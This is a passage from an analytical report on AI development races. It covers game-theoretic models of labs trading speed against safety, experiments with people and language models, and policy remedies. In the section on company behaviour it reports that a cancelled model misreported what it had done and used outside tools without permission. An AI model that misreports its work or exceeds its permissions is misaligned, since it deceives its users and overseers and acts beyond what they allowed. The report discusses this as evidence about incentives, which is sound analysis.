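Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they face a trust dilemma and need less trust as C rises. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state should pause if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will hold back at C = 2, 48 percent at C = 3 and 20 percent at C = 5. This supports Katzke and Futerman's argument about imperfect verification, but only if states consider a catastrophe several times as bad as winning is good.

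A gap in capability makes a joint pause harder. If one state is ahead by slightly more than racing could make up, the state behind joins a mutual pause only if C is at least 3.6 instead of 1.6. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

Their model has only one round, and it assumes that a pause removes all danger and that a paused state can still win. A state that could watch its rival and resume development would risk less by pausing first, but one that could cheat undetected would have more to gain from doing so. Governments' choices depend on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and safety summits as signs that the perceived cost is rising, though they say the room for a moratorium still appears limited. Root finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the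 US–China race could create conditions for cooperation.

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a grim trigger can still sustain restraint when rivals detect cheating quickly. If it is a trust dilemma, rivals may still fail to show restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. In both games, much depends on what rivals can verify. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections strict enough to reveal cheating often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of an obstacle for superintelligence, because a project would need exceptionally large data centers that inspectors could tell apart from ordinary ones. They concede that this would change if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

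## How large is the loss in a calibrated model?

The examples so far used invented numbers, so they show how losses arise but not how large they might be. Gan fits a model of a race between three AI labs to a published scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The fitted model gives the risk at the pace that is best for the labs as a group, and how much of the gap between that risk and 75 percent comes from competing for a prize.

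### The takeoff period

Gan's race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab puts a share x of its computing power, or compute, into capability research, a fixed 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers.

Each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it chooses. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of progress. Better models also help with research, so the same compute achieves ten times as much at the end of the period as at the start. At x = 50 percent, the takeoff takes 18 months. For other shares, Gan's equations give a length in months of

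T(x) = 12 · log₂(1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x))

Halving the research share adds only four months to the takeoff. Cutting it to 0.06 percent, about one eight-hundredth of the original share, stretches the takeoff to 69 months. Research nearly stops at first, but compute grows almost 3,000-fold over those 69 months, so by the end research uses more compute than the whole lab had at the start.

The hazard λ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

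λ = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·exp(−S)

F is capability, F′ is how fast it rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term is the danger of using a model of that capability, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. Gan assumes each term contributes half of the total hazard at full speed. Three quarters of that total falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a lab at full speed covers in the last three months.

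Each year of safety research reduces all later hazard by 64 percent. A slower lab therefore reaches every level of capability having done more safety research, but it also spends longer at each level. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period.

### When does a lab stop speeding up?

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize Π, which is three times as large. A lab's chance p of winning is proportional to exp(−κT), where T is its own arrival date and κ is 0.075 per month. A lab one month ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 35 percent instead of 33, and a lab one year ahead wins with 55 percent. Each lab maximises

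exp(−H)·exp(−rT)·(Πp + B)

where r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and H adds up the hazard from all labs.

Gan uses some of the baseline model's symbols differently. In the baseline model, κ measures how much safety spending lowers a developer's chance of winning, and V is the prize. In Gan's model, κ applies to months of delay, and V is the value of a month, the hazard that the industry avoids if every lab takes one month longer. Gan's π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB), which is one half for three labs, whereas Polborn's π compares the prize with one developer's loss.

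A common rule sets the same research share for every lab and maximises their joint payoff. The prize goes to one of them in any case, so the rule only weighs the hazard against the cost of waiting. It slows the labs until

V = r

A racing lab that arrives one month earlier gains r because it waits less, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds improve. With three labs, these gains are 0.25 and 2.5 percent of its payoff. Its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so arriving a month earlier adds V/3 to the total. The lab stops speeding up when V/3 reaches 2.75 percent. For N labs, the condition is

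V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

which is 8.25 percent a month for three labs. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it avoids 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

### How much of the loss comes from the prize?

The labs' choices differ from those under a common rule because the labs compete for the prize and each ignores the harm its research does to the other two. Gan removes these motives separately, and the table shows the results. The takeoff length in the second row is calculated here from the formula above.

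| Prize rewards speed? | Hazard a lab counts from its own research | V at which it stops (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One third | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Yes | All | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No | One third | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| No | All (same as a common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Racing raises the risk by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule. If the prize stops rewarding speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If the labs first count all the hazard from their own research, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and ending the reward for speed then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the reward for speed closes 65 percent of the gap.

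The order matters because the two motives multiply, as in the baseline model. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large. Either motive alone would lead to a research share of a few percent at most.

The split follows from how Gan calibrates the model, so it is not independent evidence that labs race because of the prize. Gan assumes that labs choose a research share of 50 percent and sets κ to produce that choice. Impatience and shared hazard account for 0.75 of the 8.25 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest.

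### A less dangerous takeoff

Gan repeats the exercise for a full-speed risk of 25 percent. The common rule now allows a research share of 0.72 percent and a risk of 3.8 percent, so the gap shrinks to 21 percentage points. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent. Shared hazard therefore now explains more of the gap than the prize does.

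A month of delay avoids less hazard when the technology is less dangerous, and a racing lab stops at a V of only 1.7 percent. Gan therefore has to assume a much less decisive contest to keep the research share at 50 percent. By the formulas above, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.12 in this case, compared with 2.5 in the 75 percent case. If the contest were as decisive as in the 75 percent case, the labs would put the maximum of 95 percent into research, and the risk would be about 30 percent.

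### Two labs or five

The next table covers both of Gan's assumptions about hazard. In the first, the industry's total hazard is fixed for a given research share. In the second, each lab adds its own hazard. The figures for the second are calculated here from Gan's equations.

| Labs | Research share, fixed industry hazard | Risk | Research share, fixed hazard per lab | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
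| 2 | 11% | 53% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 35% | 87% |

With a fixed industry hazard, a fourth lab pushes research to its upper limit, so a fifth changes nothing.

The number of labs affects research more than it affects risk. Going from two labs to three more than quadruples the research share in the first version, but shortens the takeoff only from 28 months to 18.

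### One gap, several ratios

The estimated loss from racing depends heavily on how one measures it. The last two rows of the next table are calculated from Gan's payoff formula and include the cost of waiting.

| Racing compared with a common rule | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Additional risk, in percentage points | 69 | 21 |
| Risk, racing divided by common rule | 13 | 6.6 |
| Chance of survival, common rule divided by racing | 3.8 | 1.3 |
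| Labs' payoff, common rule divided by racing | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Labs' shortfall from an immediate and safe arrival, racing divided by common rule | 3.7 | 1.9 |

If we count only the labs' payoffs, the price of anarchy in the 75 percent case is at least 3.3. It could be higher, because the game may have a worse equilibrium and the labs might do better with unequal research shares. The common rule cuts the risk to a thirteenth, but it also delays the payoff by more than four years. At Gan's discount rate, a wait of 69 months reduces the payoff's value by 16 percent.

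The ratio of 13 compares risks, measured as losses from certain success, and the ratio of 3.8 compares survival chances, measured as gains from certain catastrophe. The two ratios can rank races differently. In one of Gan's tests, the contest stays the same while the length of a full-speed takeoff varies. Racing raises the risk from 9.8 to 77 percent with a 9-month takeoff, and from 3.8 to 66 percent with a 36-month takeoff. The slow takeoff has the larger loss by the ratio of risks (17 compared with 8), but the fast takeoff has the larger loss by the ratio of survival chances (3.9 compared with 2.8).

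Medical research has the same problem. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* shows that relative risks can give different answers about which patients a treatment helps most, depending on whether one counts deaths or survivors. The difference between two risks is the same size either way. In the model, it is 67 percentage points for the fast takeoff and 62 for the slow one.

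Welfare ratios become meaningless once a catastrophe does enough additional harm. Suppose success is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs the public D. The labs ignore D, so the risk remains 75 percent in the race and 5.8 percent under their common rule. Leaving out the cost of waiting, expected welfare is:

| Public loss D | Racing | Common rule | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.8 | 0.69 |
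| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.92 | 37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.88 | −1.8 | 1.38 |
| 20 | −14.75 | −0.22 | 0.015 | 14.5 |

The ratio rises without limit as D approaches one third, where the race is worth nothing, and then turns negative. When both outcomes are worse than having no technology, the ratio is positive again but close to zero, even though the loss from racing is larger than before. The difference rises steadily throughout.

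Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009) encountered this problem in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, which studies how a group can pay for a shared service. Welfare is the service's value to its users minus its cost, so even the best outcome may have welfare only slightly above zero. Any mechanism that makes people report their true values and covers its costs then sometimes provides nothing, which makes the ratio infinite.

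They therefore bound the difference in welfare by a multiple of the cost of the best outcome. They also show that ratios can be used again if the aim is to minimise a social cost, defined as the cost of the service plus the value that excluded users miss. Social cost ranks outcomes in the same order as welfare but gives different ratios. Switching from survival to risk in Gan's race also preserves the ranking and changes the ratios.

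Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, give an example in which all drivers must first use the same access road. This doesn't change their later choices, but the added time pushes the price of anarchy towards 1. The paper proposes measuring each driver's savings relative to the travel time at which that driver would stay home. A lab has no such safe option. The ratio of 3.8 uses the catastrophe as its reference point, which works only if nobody counts losses beyond the value of success.

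### How much depends on the inputs?

The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. Its authors offer these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also uses their guess that strict safety rules could cut the risk to about 40 percent. To work out how productive safety research is, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve this reduction.

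The risk from racing depends little on the assumed research share. It is 66 percent if labs choose a share of 25 percent and 79 percent if they choose 75 percent. The decisiveness of the contest matters more. If κ were half as large, the labs would put 8 percent into research and the risk would be 49 percent. Doubling κ would raise the risk only to 81 percent, because research would then reach its upper limit.

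If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would respond by speeding up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. If safety research were 25 percent less productive, the risk from racing would rise to 89 percent. In an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that a regulator can guarantee both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline for development only if it knows a minimum value for this productivity.

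Labs in Gan's model cannot choose how much compute to devote to safety. Gan has to fix this amount because the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so a lab that could choose would move compute from customers to safety without lowering its payoff. The model therefore leaves out the choice that matters most in the baseline model, and competition affects safety only through speed.

The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Slowing down then reduces the risk less, because each month near the frontier is more dangerous. With a 9-month takeoff, V is highest at a research share of 16 percent and falls at higher shares. A lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either to slow almost to zero or to race as fast as possible, so no value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium. If κ stays at 0.075, the labs still race, putting 95 percent into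 research, and removing the contest first still closes 91 percent of the gap.

Takeoffs this short are well within the range that forecasters expect. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months from the AI Futures Project's model. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), that model already allows for the time needed to retrain AI systems on improved algorithms, a change that makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

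The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Impatience and shared hazard alone would then push the labs' research share above 50 percent, leaving none of it to attribute to the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't limited to a full-speed takeoff, so an estimate for full speed should be higher, but it could still be close to the level at which the contest adds nothing.

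Foreign rivals would greatly reduce what domestic labs can achieve by slowing down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country that starts six months behind and always develops at full speed. The country would overtake labs that follow the common rule after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, the labs need a research share of at least 0.85 percent, which gives a worldwide risk of 72 percent. With safety research at 5 percent, the best constant share is 2.5 percent, and the risk is 57 percent instead of 80. The labs could reduce the risk further if they also did more safety research.

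These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as one country completes its takeoff. If the other country's takeoff continues, the risk is 99 percent in the race and 83 percent with a research share of 2.5 percent.

Neither paper counts effects on the public, and the benefits of earlier AI could justify a faster pace than under the labs' common rule. The condition V = r shows how large those benefits would have to be. Suppose society would lose only the value of the technology in a catastrophe, and would lose 0.75 percent of that value with each month of delay. The best common pace then carries a risk of 12 percent. The race's pace would be optimal only if society lost 8.25 percent of the technology's value with each month of delay, or well over half of it in a year.

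## Do people, AI models and companies behave as the equilibria predict?

The price of anarchy measures the loss in the worst equilibrium, so it predicts the actual loss only if players end up close to that equilibrium. Otherwise the loss can be smaller or larger. In the first prisoner's dilemma, two developers that each work fast half the time have an expected total cost of 14 instead of 20, which lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.75. In the baseline model with two developers, L = 100 and no prize, the price of anarchy is only 1.05. But if each developer wrongly expects the other to pay for all the safety work, neither pays anything and a catastrophe is certain. Their total loss is then 200, which is 32 times the minimum of 6.3.

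The bounds for players who learn over many rounds may not apply to races either, so we have to look at what players actually do.

### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play rival companies in a game based on Han and colleagues' model. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Two safe players earn 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If the players choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

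The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length is nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Tied players each face their own risk, and a player who finishes behind faces none.

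Suppose first that each player is either always safe or always unsafe. If p is the maximum risk, the expected payoffs are:

- 59 each if both are safe
- 68(1 − p) each if both are unsafe
- 121.6(1 − p) for an unsafe player and 5.4 for its safe rival

Safe play by both is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.515. Unsafe play by both is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, so p must be at most 0.921. Between these values, both are equilibria. The 60 and 90 percent groups are both in this range, so the simple version of the theory does not predict a difference between them.

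Fernández Domingos and Han also allow two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always playing safe is then an equilibrium in none of the three groups, because a rival can take one unsafe step at the start, play safe afterwards and win at little risk. At 10 and 60 percent, players in equilibrium are unsafe in every round. At 90 percent, they start safe and copy each other, so nobody is ever unsafe. This last prediction holds only if players are limited to the four strategies. Against a rival that starts safe and copies, a player could raise its expected payoff from 59 to about 61 by taking a single unsafe step in the fifth round, when the race may be about to end.

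Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished the experiment. The next table compares their choices from the second round on with the predictions. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes both players act unsafely at the average rate, finish tied and play nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Equilibria, two strategies | Equilibria, four strategies | People's unsafe choices | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Payoff at people's rate |
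|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | Both unsafe | 64% | 61 | 61 |
| 60% | Both safe or both unsafe | Both unsafe | 56% | 27 | 43 |
| 90% | Both safe or both unsafe | Both safe | 56% | 7 | 32 |

People did not settle near any of these equilibria. At 60 percent, two safe players would earn about 1.4 times as much as people did, and 2.2 times as much as players in the four-strategy equilibrium. At 90 percent, two safe players would earn about 1.9 times as much as people did. People therefore did worse than the four-strategy equilibrium, which has no loss, but much better than two players who are always unsafe, for whom the ratio is 8.7.

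Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They later added a 10 percent group, which made more unsafe choices than the other two, but 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After controlling for nationality and other personal traits, the difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant.

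### Copying rivals and falling behind

The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. If a player had just chosen safe, their odds of choosing unsafe in the next round were nearly twice as high when their rival had chosen unsafe. Part of this may be because some pairs were less careful than others throughout. With a separate baseline for each pair, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

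The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. After an unsafe choice against a safe rival, players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose unsafe again. The idea that players who are behind take more risks does fit the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which weak teams take the most risks when each team knows only its own capability.

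Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analysis, after their planned tests had found nothing. They describe the patterns as associations, not causes. People's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, didn't predict unsafe play.

The main limitation here is that the risk is private. An unsafe player can take the prize from its rival but cannot destroy the rival's earnings. A player who finishes behind also cannot suffer a setback, however many risks either player took, whereas a shared catastrophe would harm the loser too. The ratios of 1.4 and 1.9 measure what people lost by risking their own winnings. They don't show how much people would lose by ignoring harm to each other, or whether companies would act like individuals playing for £2.

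### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

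The AI models also differed in how they responded to risk. The first row of the next table gives the four-strategy model's prediction when players gradually switch to more successful strategies.

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-strategy prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
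| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of these five models shows the sharp drop that the theory predicts between 60 and 90 percent. By the same rough calculation as for people, the ratio of safe to actual payoffs at 90 percent ranges from 1.1 for GPT-5-nano to 2.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk, 10 percent, and almost never at the highest. It was unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, which suggests that it was also mostly safe at 60 percent, where the four-strategy equilibrium is unsafe. Two copies that play this way get close to the best joint result at every level of risk, including 10 percent, where two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. But copies of one model tend to choose alike, an advantage that rival companies would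 not have.

People's play varied much more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two. A model can also match the human average and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move.

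Instructions also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Across the models they tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, and a company could change the model's behavior by changing one sentence.

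It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changes the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do better.

### Three, four and five companies

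Pham and colleagues also ran races with more companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Unsafe choices | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often in last place (33 percent) than in the lead (20 percent), but GPT-5.4-nano was about equally unsafe in every position.

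These races can't settle the theoretical disagreement about the number of developers, because the payoffs change with the size of the group. All companies together share 4 points per round, and each safe company gives up 1 point. If everybody is safe, each company gains 0.33 points per round in a group of three, gains nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five. Adding companies therefore lowers the payoff from safe work as well as increasing the number of rivals. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

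### What companies do under pressure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes how competition can discourage testing, because a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose market share to a less cautious rival. It also describes how several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work in practice.

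Competitive pressure doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. In the earlier example with two developers, a prize of 10 makes both cut safety, but the price of anarchy rises only from 1.05 to 1.23.

Even selfish developers take some precautions, so visible caution doesn't show that the loss is small either. With a prize of 100, the same two developers still remove nine tenths of the risk and might look careful, but the price of anarchy is 3.5.

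In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a rare step for a major developer. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task or used outside tools without permission.

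This is evidence against the view that competition forces a developer to release whatever it has. But it doesn't show that OpenAI gave up profit for the common good. An agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions can harm paying customers, so OpenAI would probably have borne much of the loss itself. In Tsoy's model, competing firms have strong reasons to prevent failures of this kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition need not reduce safety when reliable systems benefit their developers.

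OpenAI also had other new products to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI therefore probably lost less by cancelling the next model than a company that had fallen behind would have.

Holding back a release is also different from slowing down research. Zeff reports that OpenAI planned to focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. In Gan's model, the danger depends on how fast labs develop new capabilities, and OpenAI's decision may not have changed that speed.

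Estimating the loss from a decision like this requires knowing how much risk it avoided and how much delay it caused. In Gan's model, racing labs require a much larger cut in risk for each month of delay than cooperating labs would, but both would shelve a sufficiently dangerous AI model. They would decide differently about AI models with less serious problems, and outsiders rarely hear about those cases because a company that cuts a round of testing short has no reason to announce it.

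## Which interventions reduce the loss, and by how much?

In Pigou's example, a toll on the narrow road removes the whole loss. When a fraction x of the drivers use the narrow road, each of them delays the others by x hours in total. At the optimum x is one half, so the right toll is worth half an hour of a driver's time. Drivers on the narrow road then spend half an hour and pay the toll, drivers on the wide road spend an hour, and half the drivers take each. But drivers gain nothing unless the road authority returns the money, because each still gives up an hour, or the equivalent in time and money.

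### Charging for missing safety

The same reasoning gives a charge for the baseline model. At the social optimum, another unit of safety would reduce each developer's expected harm by 1/N, so it is worth (N − 1)/N to the others. Suppose a regulator sets a standard of ln(NL)/N units of safety per developer and charges (N − 1)/N for each missing unit. Dropping a unit then saves a developer only 1/N, which is no more than the expected harm it adds for that developer, so everybody meets the standard. The charge is 0.5 for two developers and 0.9 for ten.

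If the developers also compete for a prize, the charge has to cancel what they gain by taking the prize from one another. It becomes

((N − 1)/N) · (1 + κV/N)

For two developers with V = 100 and κ = 0.36, the formula gives a charge of 9.5 per missing unit of safety work, of which 9 offsets the prize. Both developers then meet the standard and pay nothing, and the price of anarchy falls from 3.5 to 1. With ten developers, the formula gives 4.1, but one developer could still gain by dropping all its safety work, so the charge has to be about 4.5. These results, like the others for the baseline model, are this report's own calculations.

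A regulator that ignored the prize and charged only 0.5 would lower the price of anarchy only from 3.5 to 3.4. Making each developer liable for the harm to both would lower it to 2.1, because liability, unlike a fixed charge, grows with the risk.

Mistakes about the size of the catastrophe, L, matter less than one might expect, because L affects the standard but not the rate of the charge. If the regulator believes L is 10 when it is 100, the standard is too low, the risk is 5 percent and the price of anarchy is 2.1. If it believes L is 1,000, the standard is too high, but spending the optimal amount and paying the charge on the rest is still an equilibrium. Underestimating the prize by half does as much damage as underestimating L tenfold.

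Measurement is the harder problem. A road authority can see which road a driver takes, but a regulator that charges developers for spending too little on safety may get spending that only appears to improve safety.

### Can developers pay one another?

Developers could also try to solve the problem by paying one another. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, compare two such schemes for computer users whose security depends on one another. They want a scheme that achieves the social optimum, needs no outside money, and leaves each user better off joining than staying out while the others take part.

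In the Externality mechanism, each user proposes investments and prices for all users. The mechanism uses the average of the proposed investments, and the payments always add up to zero. In equilibrium, each user pays for the benefit it gets from everyone's investment and receives money for its own. In the baseline model without a prize, this would split the cost of safety equally, regardless of who did the safety work.

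With three developers and L = 100, each developer's total cost is 2.23 under the scheme and 2.54 if they spend equally without one, so all three prefer the scheme to having none. But each would like to stay out while the other two cooperate, because those two would still buy 5.30 units of safety for their own benefit and the outsider's cost would be only 0.50.

The Pivotal mechanism solves this by paying each user what its participation saves the others. Everybody joins, but outsiders have to fund the payments. In the three-developer example, the payments total 5.49, nearly as much as the 5.70 spent on safety. Any scheme that keeps all three in at the optimum would need at least 5.20 from outsiders. The optimum costs 6.70, and each developer will stay only if its own cost is at most 0.50, so together they can cover at most 1.50.

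Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no payment scheme can guarantee all three properties in every security game. In one of their counterexamples, a central user's investment protects everybody, and only that user should invest. If the risk falls exponentially with investment and a unit of security costs c, their conditions imply a deficit of at least c(ln N − 1) for N users, which is positive when there are three or more.

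Their other counterexample uses a smooth approximation of the weakest-link rule, and it is less discouraging for a small industry. The deficit appears only if the number of users exceeds

e^ρ · 2^(1 − ρ)

where a larger ρ means a closer approximation. At ρ = 10 that is 43 users. With fewer, the Externality mechanism meets all three requirements, because a user that leaves and cuts its own security also exposes itself.

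The schemes tend to need outside money most where there is most to gain. In one family of total-effort games, Naghizadeh and Liu find that as users depend less on each other, the schemes come closer to working without outside money, but the price of anarchy also falls, so there is less to gain.

An agreement that lapses unless every developer joins would avoid the problem, provided the threat to let it lapse is believable. In the three-developer example, the threat can be believable. If two developers carry on without the third, they pay 3.15 each, compared with 2.54 each if the agreement lapses and all three go back to equal spending. They would therefore rather let it lapse, unless they expected the third to contribute nothing either way.

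### Dearer compute and targeted subsidies

A government may find it easier to change the price of compute than to measure safety. In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. Using X for performance gives a performance level of p = B·X^β. Using Y for safety gives odds of

s = A · Y^α · p^(−θ)

that the developer does not cause a disaster. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

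For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 1/2, and a higher price makes developers halve both uses of compute. If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety rise by 19 percent, so a 10 percent risk falls to 8.5 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds of safety fall by 16 percent, and the same risk rises to 11.7 percent. A compute tax could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on θ, and researchers know much less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does.

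A small subsidy for a single developer may make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one brings the probability of safety close to 1, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This is a numerical result from a model in which developers can't enter or leave the race.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that if better performance makes safety much harder, subsidising the more productive developer is usually better, since helping the laggard makes the race closer. A subsidy typically helps when it goes to a developer that considers safety much harder to achieve than its rivals do, but often makes things worse when the recipient is only somewhat more cautious.

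### Making victory worth less

A windfall clause is a pledge by developers to give away part of any very large profits. It weakens the motive to race by shrinking the prize. In the baseline example with two developers and V = 100, giving away half the prize lowers the risk from 10 to 5.5 percent and the price of anarchy from 3.5 to 2.2. Giving away 90 percent lowers the price of anarchy to 1.23.

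It matters who receives the money. In Tan's model of the race to AGI, what counts is the difference between deploying first and deploying second. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates Tan's thresholds for a loser that receives a share S of the prize. With a deployment cost of 10, an even chance of success and a loss of 200 for each player after a failure, as before, they are:

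| Loser's share of the prize | Prize above which each player wants to deploy first | Prize above which deploying first has a positive expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 220 |
| 25% | 40 | 293 |
| 40% | 100 | 367 |
| 47.6% | 420 | 420 |

If the winner gives the other player 47.6 percent of the prize, the range in which players race at an expected loss disappears, and the resulting threshold of 420 is also the best one for the two players together. With an exactly equal split, neither player would ever deploy, because only the first to deploy pays the cost of 10 and each would wait for the other. If the winner instead gives half the prize to outsiders, the two thresholds double to 40 and 440, and the range in which players race at an expected loss widens.

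A pledge to the public and a pledge to rivals are therefore different policies. Both must be binding before the race is decided, because the winner will then have a strong incentive to break them.

### A matchmaker that charges for deals

Most of these proposals need somebody with the power to compel payment. Kapelko tries to avoid this with a matchmaker that pairs labs that could gain by sharing compute, data or research findings. It charges a fee for each deal and spends the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended. Labs join voluntarily because the matchmaker saves them the trouble of finding a partner and verifying the deal.

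The matchmaker's fee must be lower than both the cost of arranging a deal directly and the gain from the deal. It must also cover the expected harm from the faster progress the deal causes, or the matchmaker would be subsidising the race. And labs that have met through the matchmaker must not start dealing without it. Kapelko argues that they won't, since a lab caught doing so would lose its future deals and there are few other partners.

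Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin, but the formulas in the paper suggest otherwise for large catastrophes. Let λ be the yearly rate at which safety research makes deployment safer, τ the years of research before deployment, μ the growth rate of a lab's value V, and D the loss from a catastrophe. For two equal labs, the fee that covers the harm is below the gain from the deal only if

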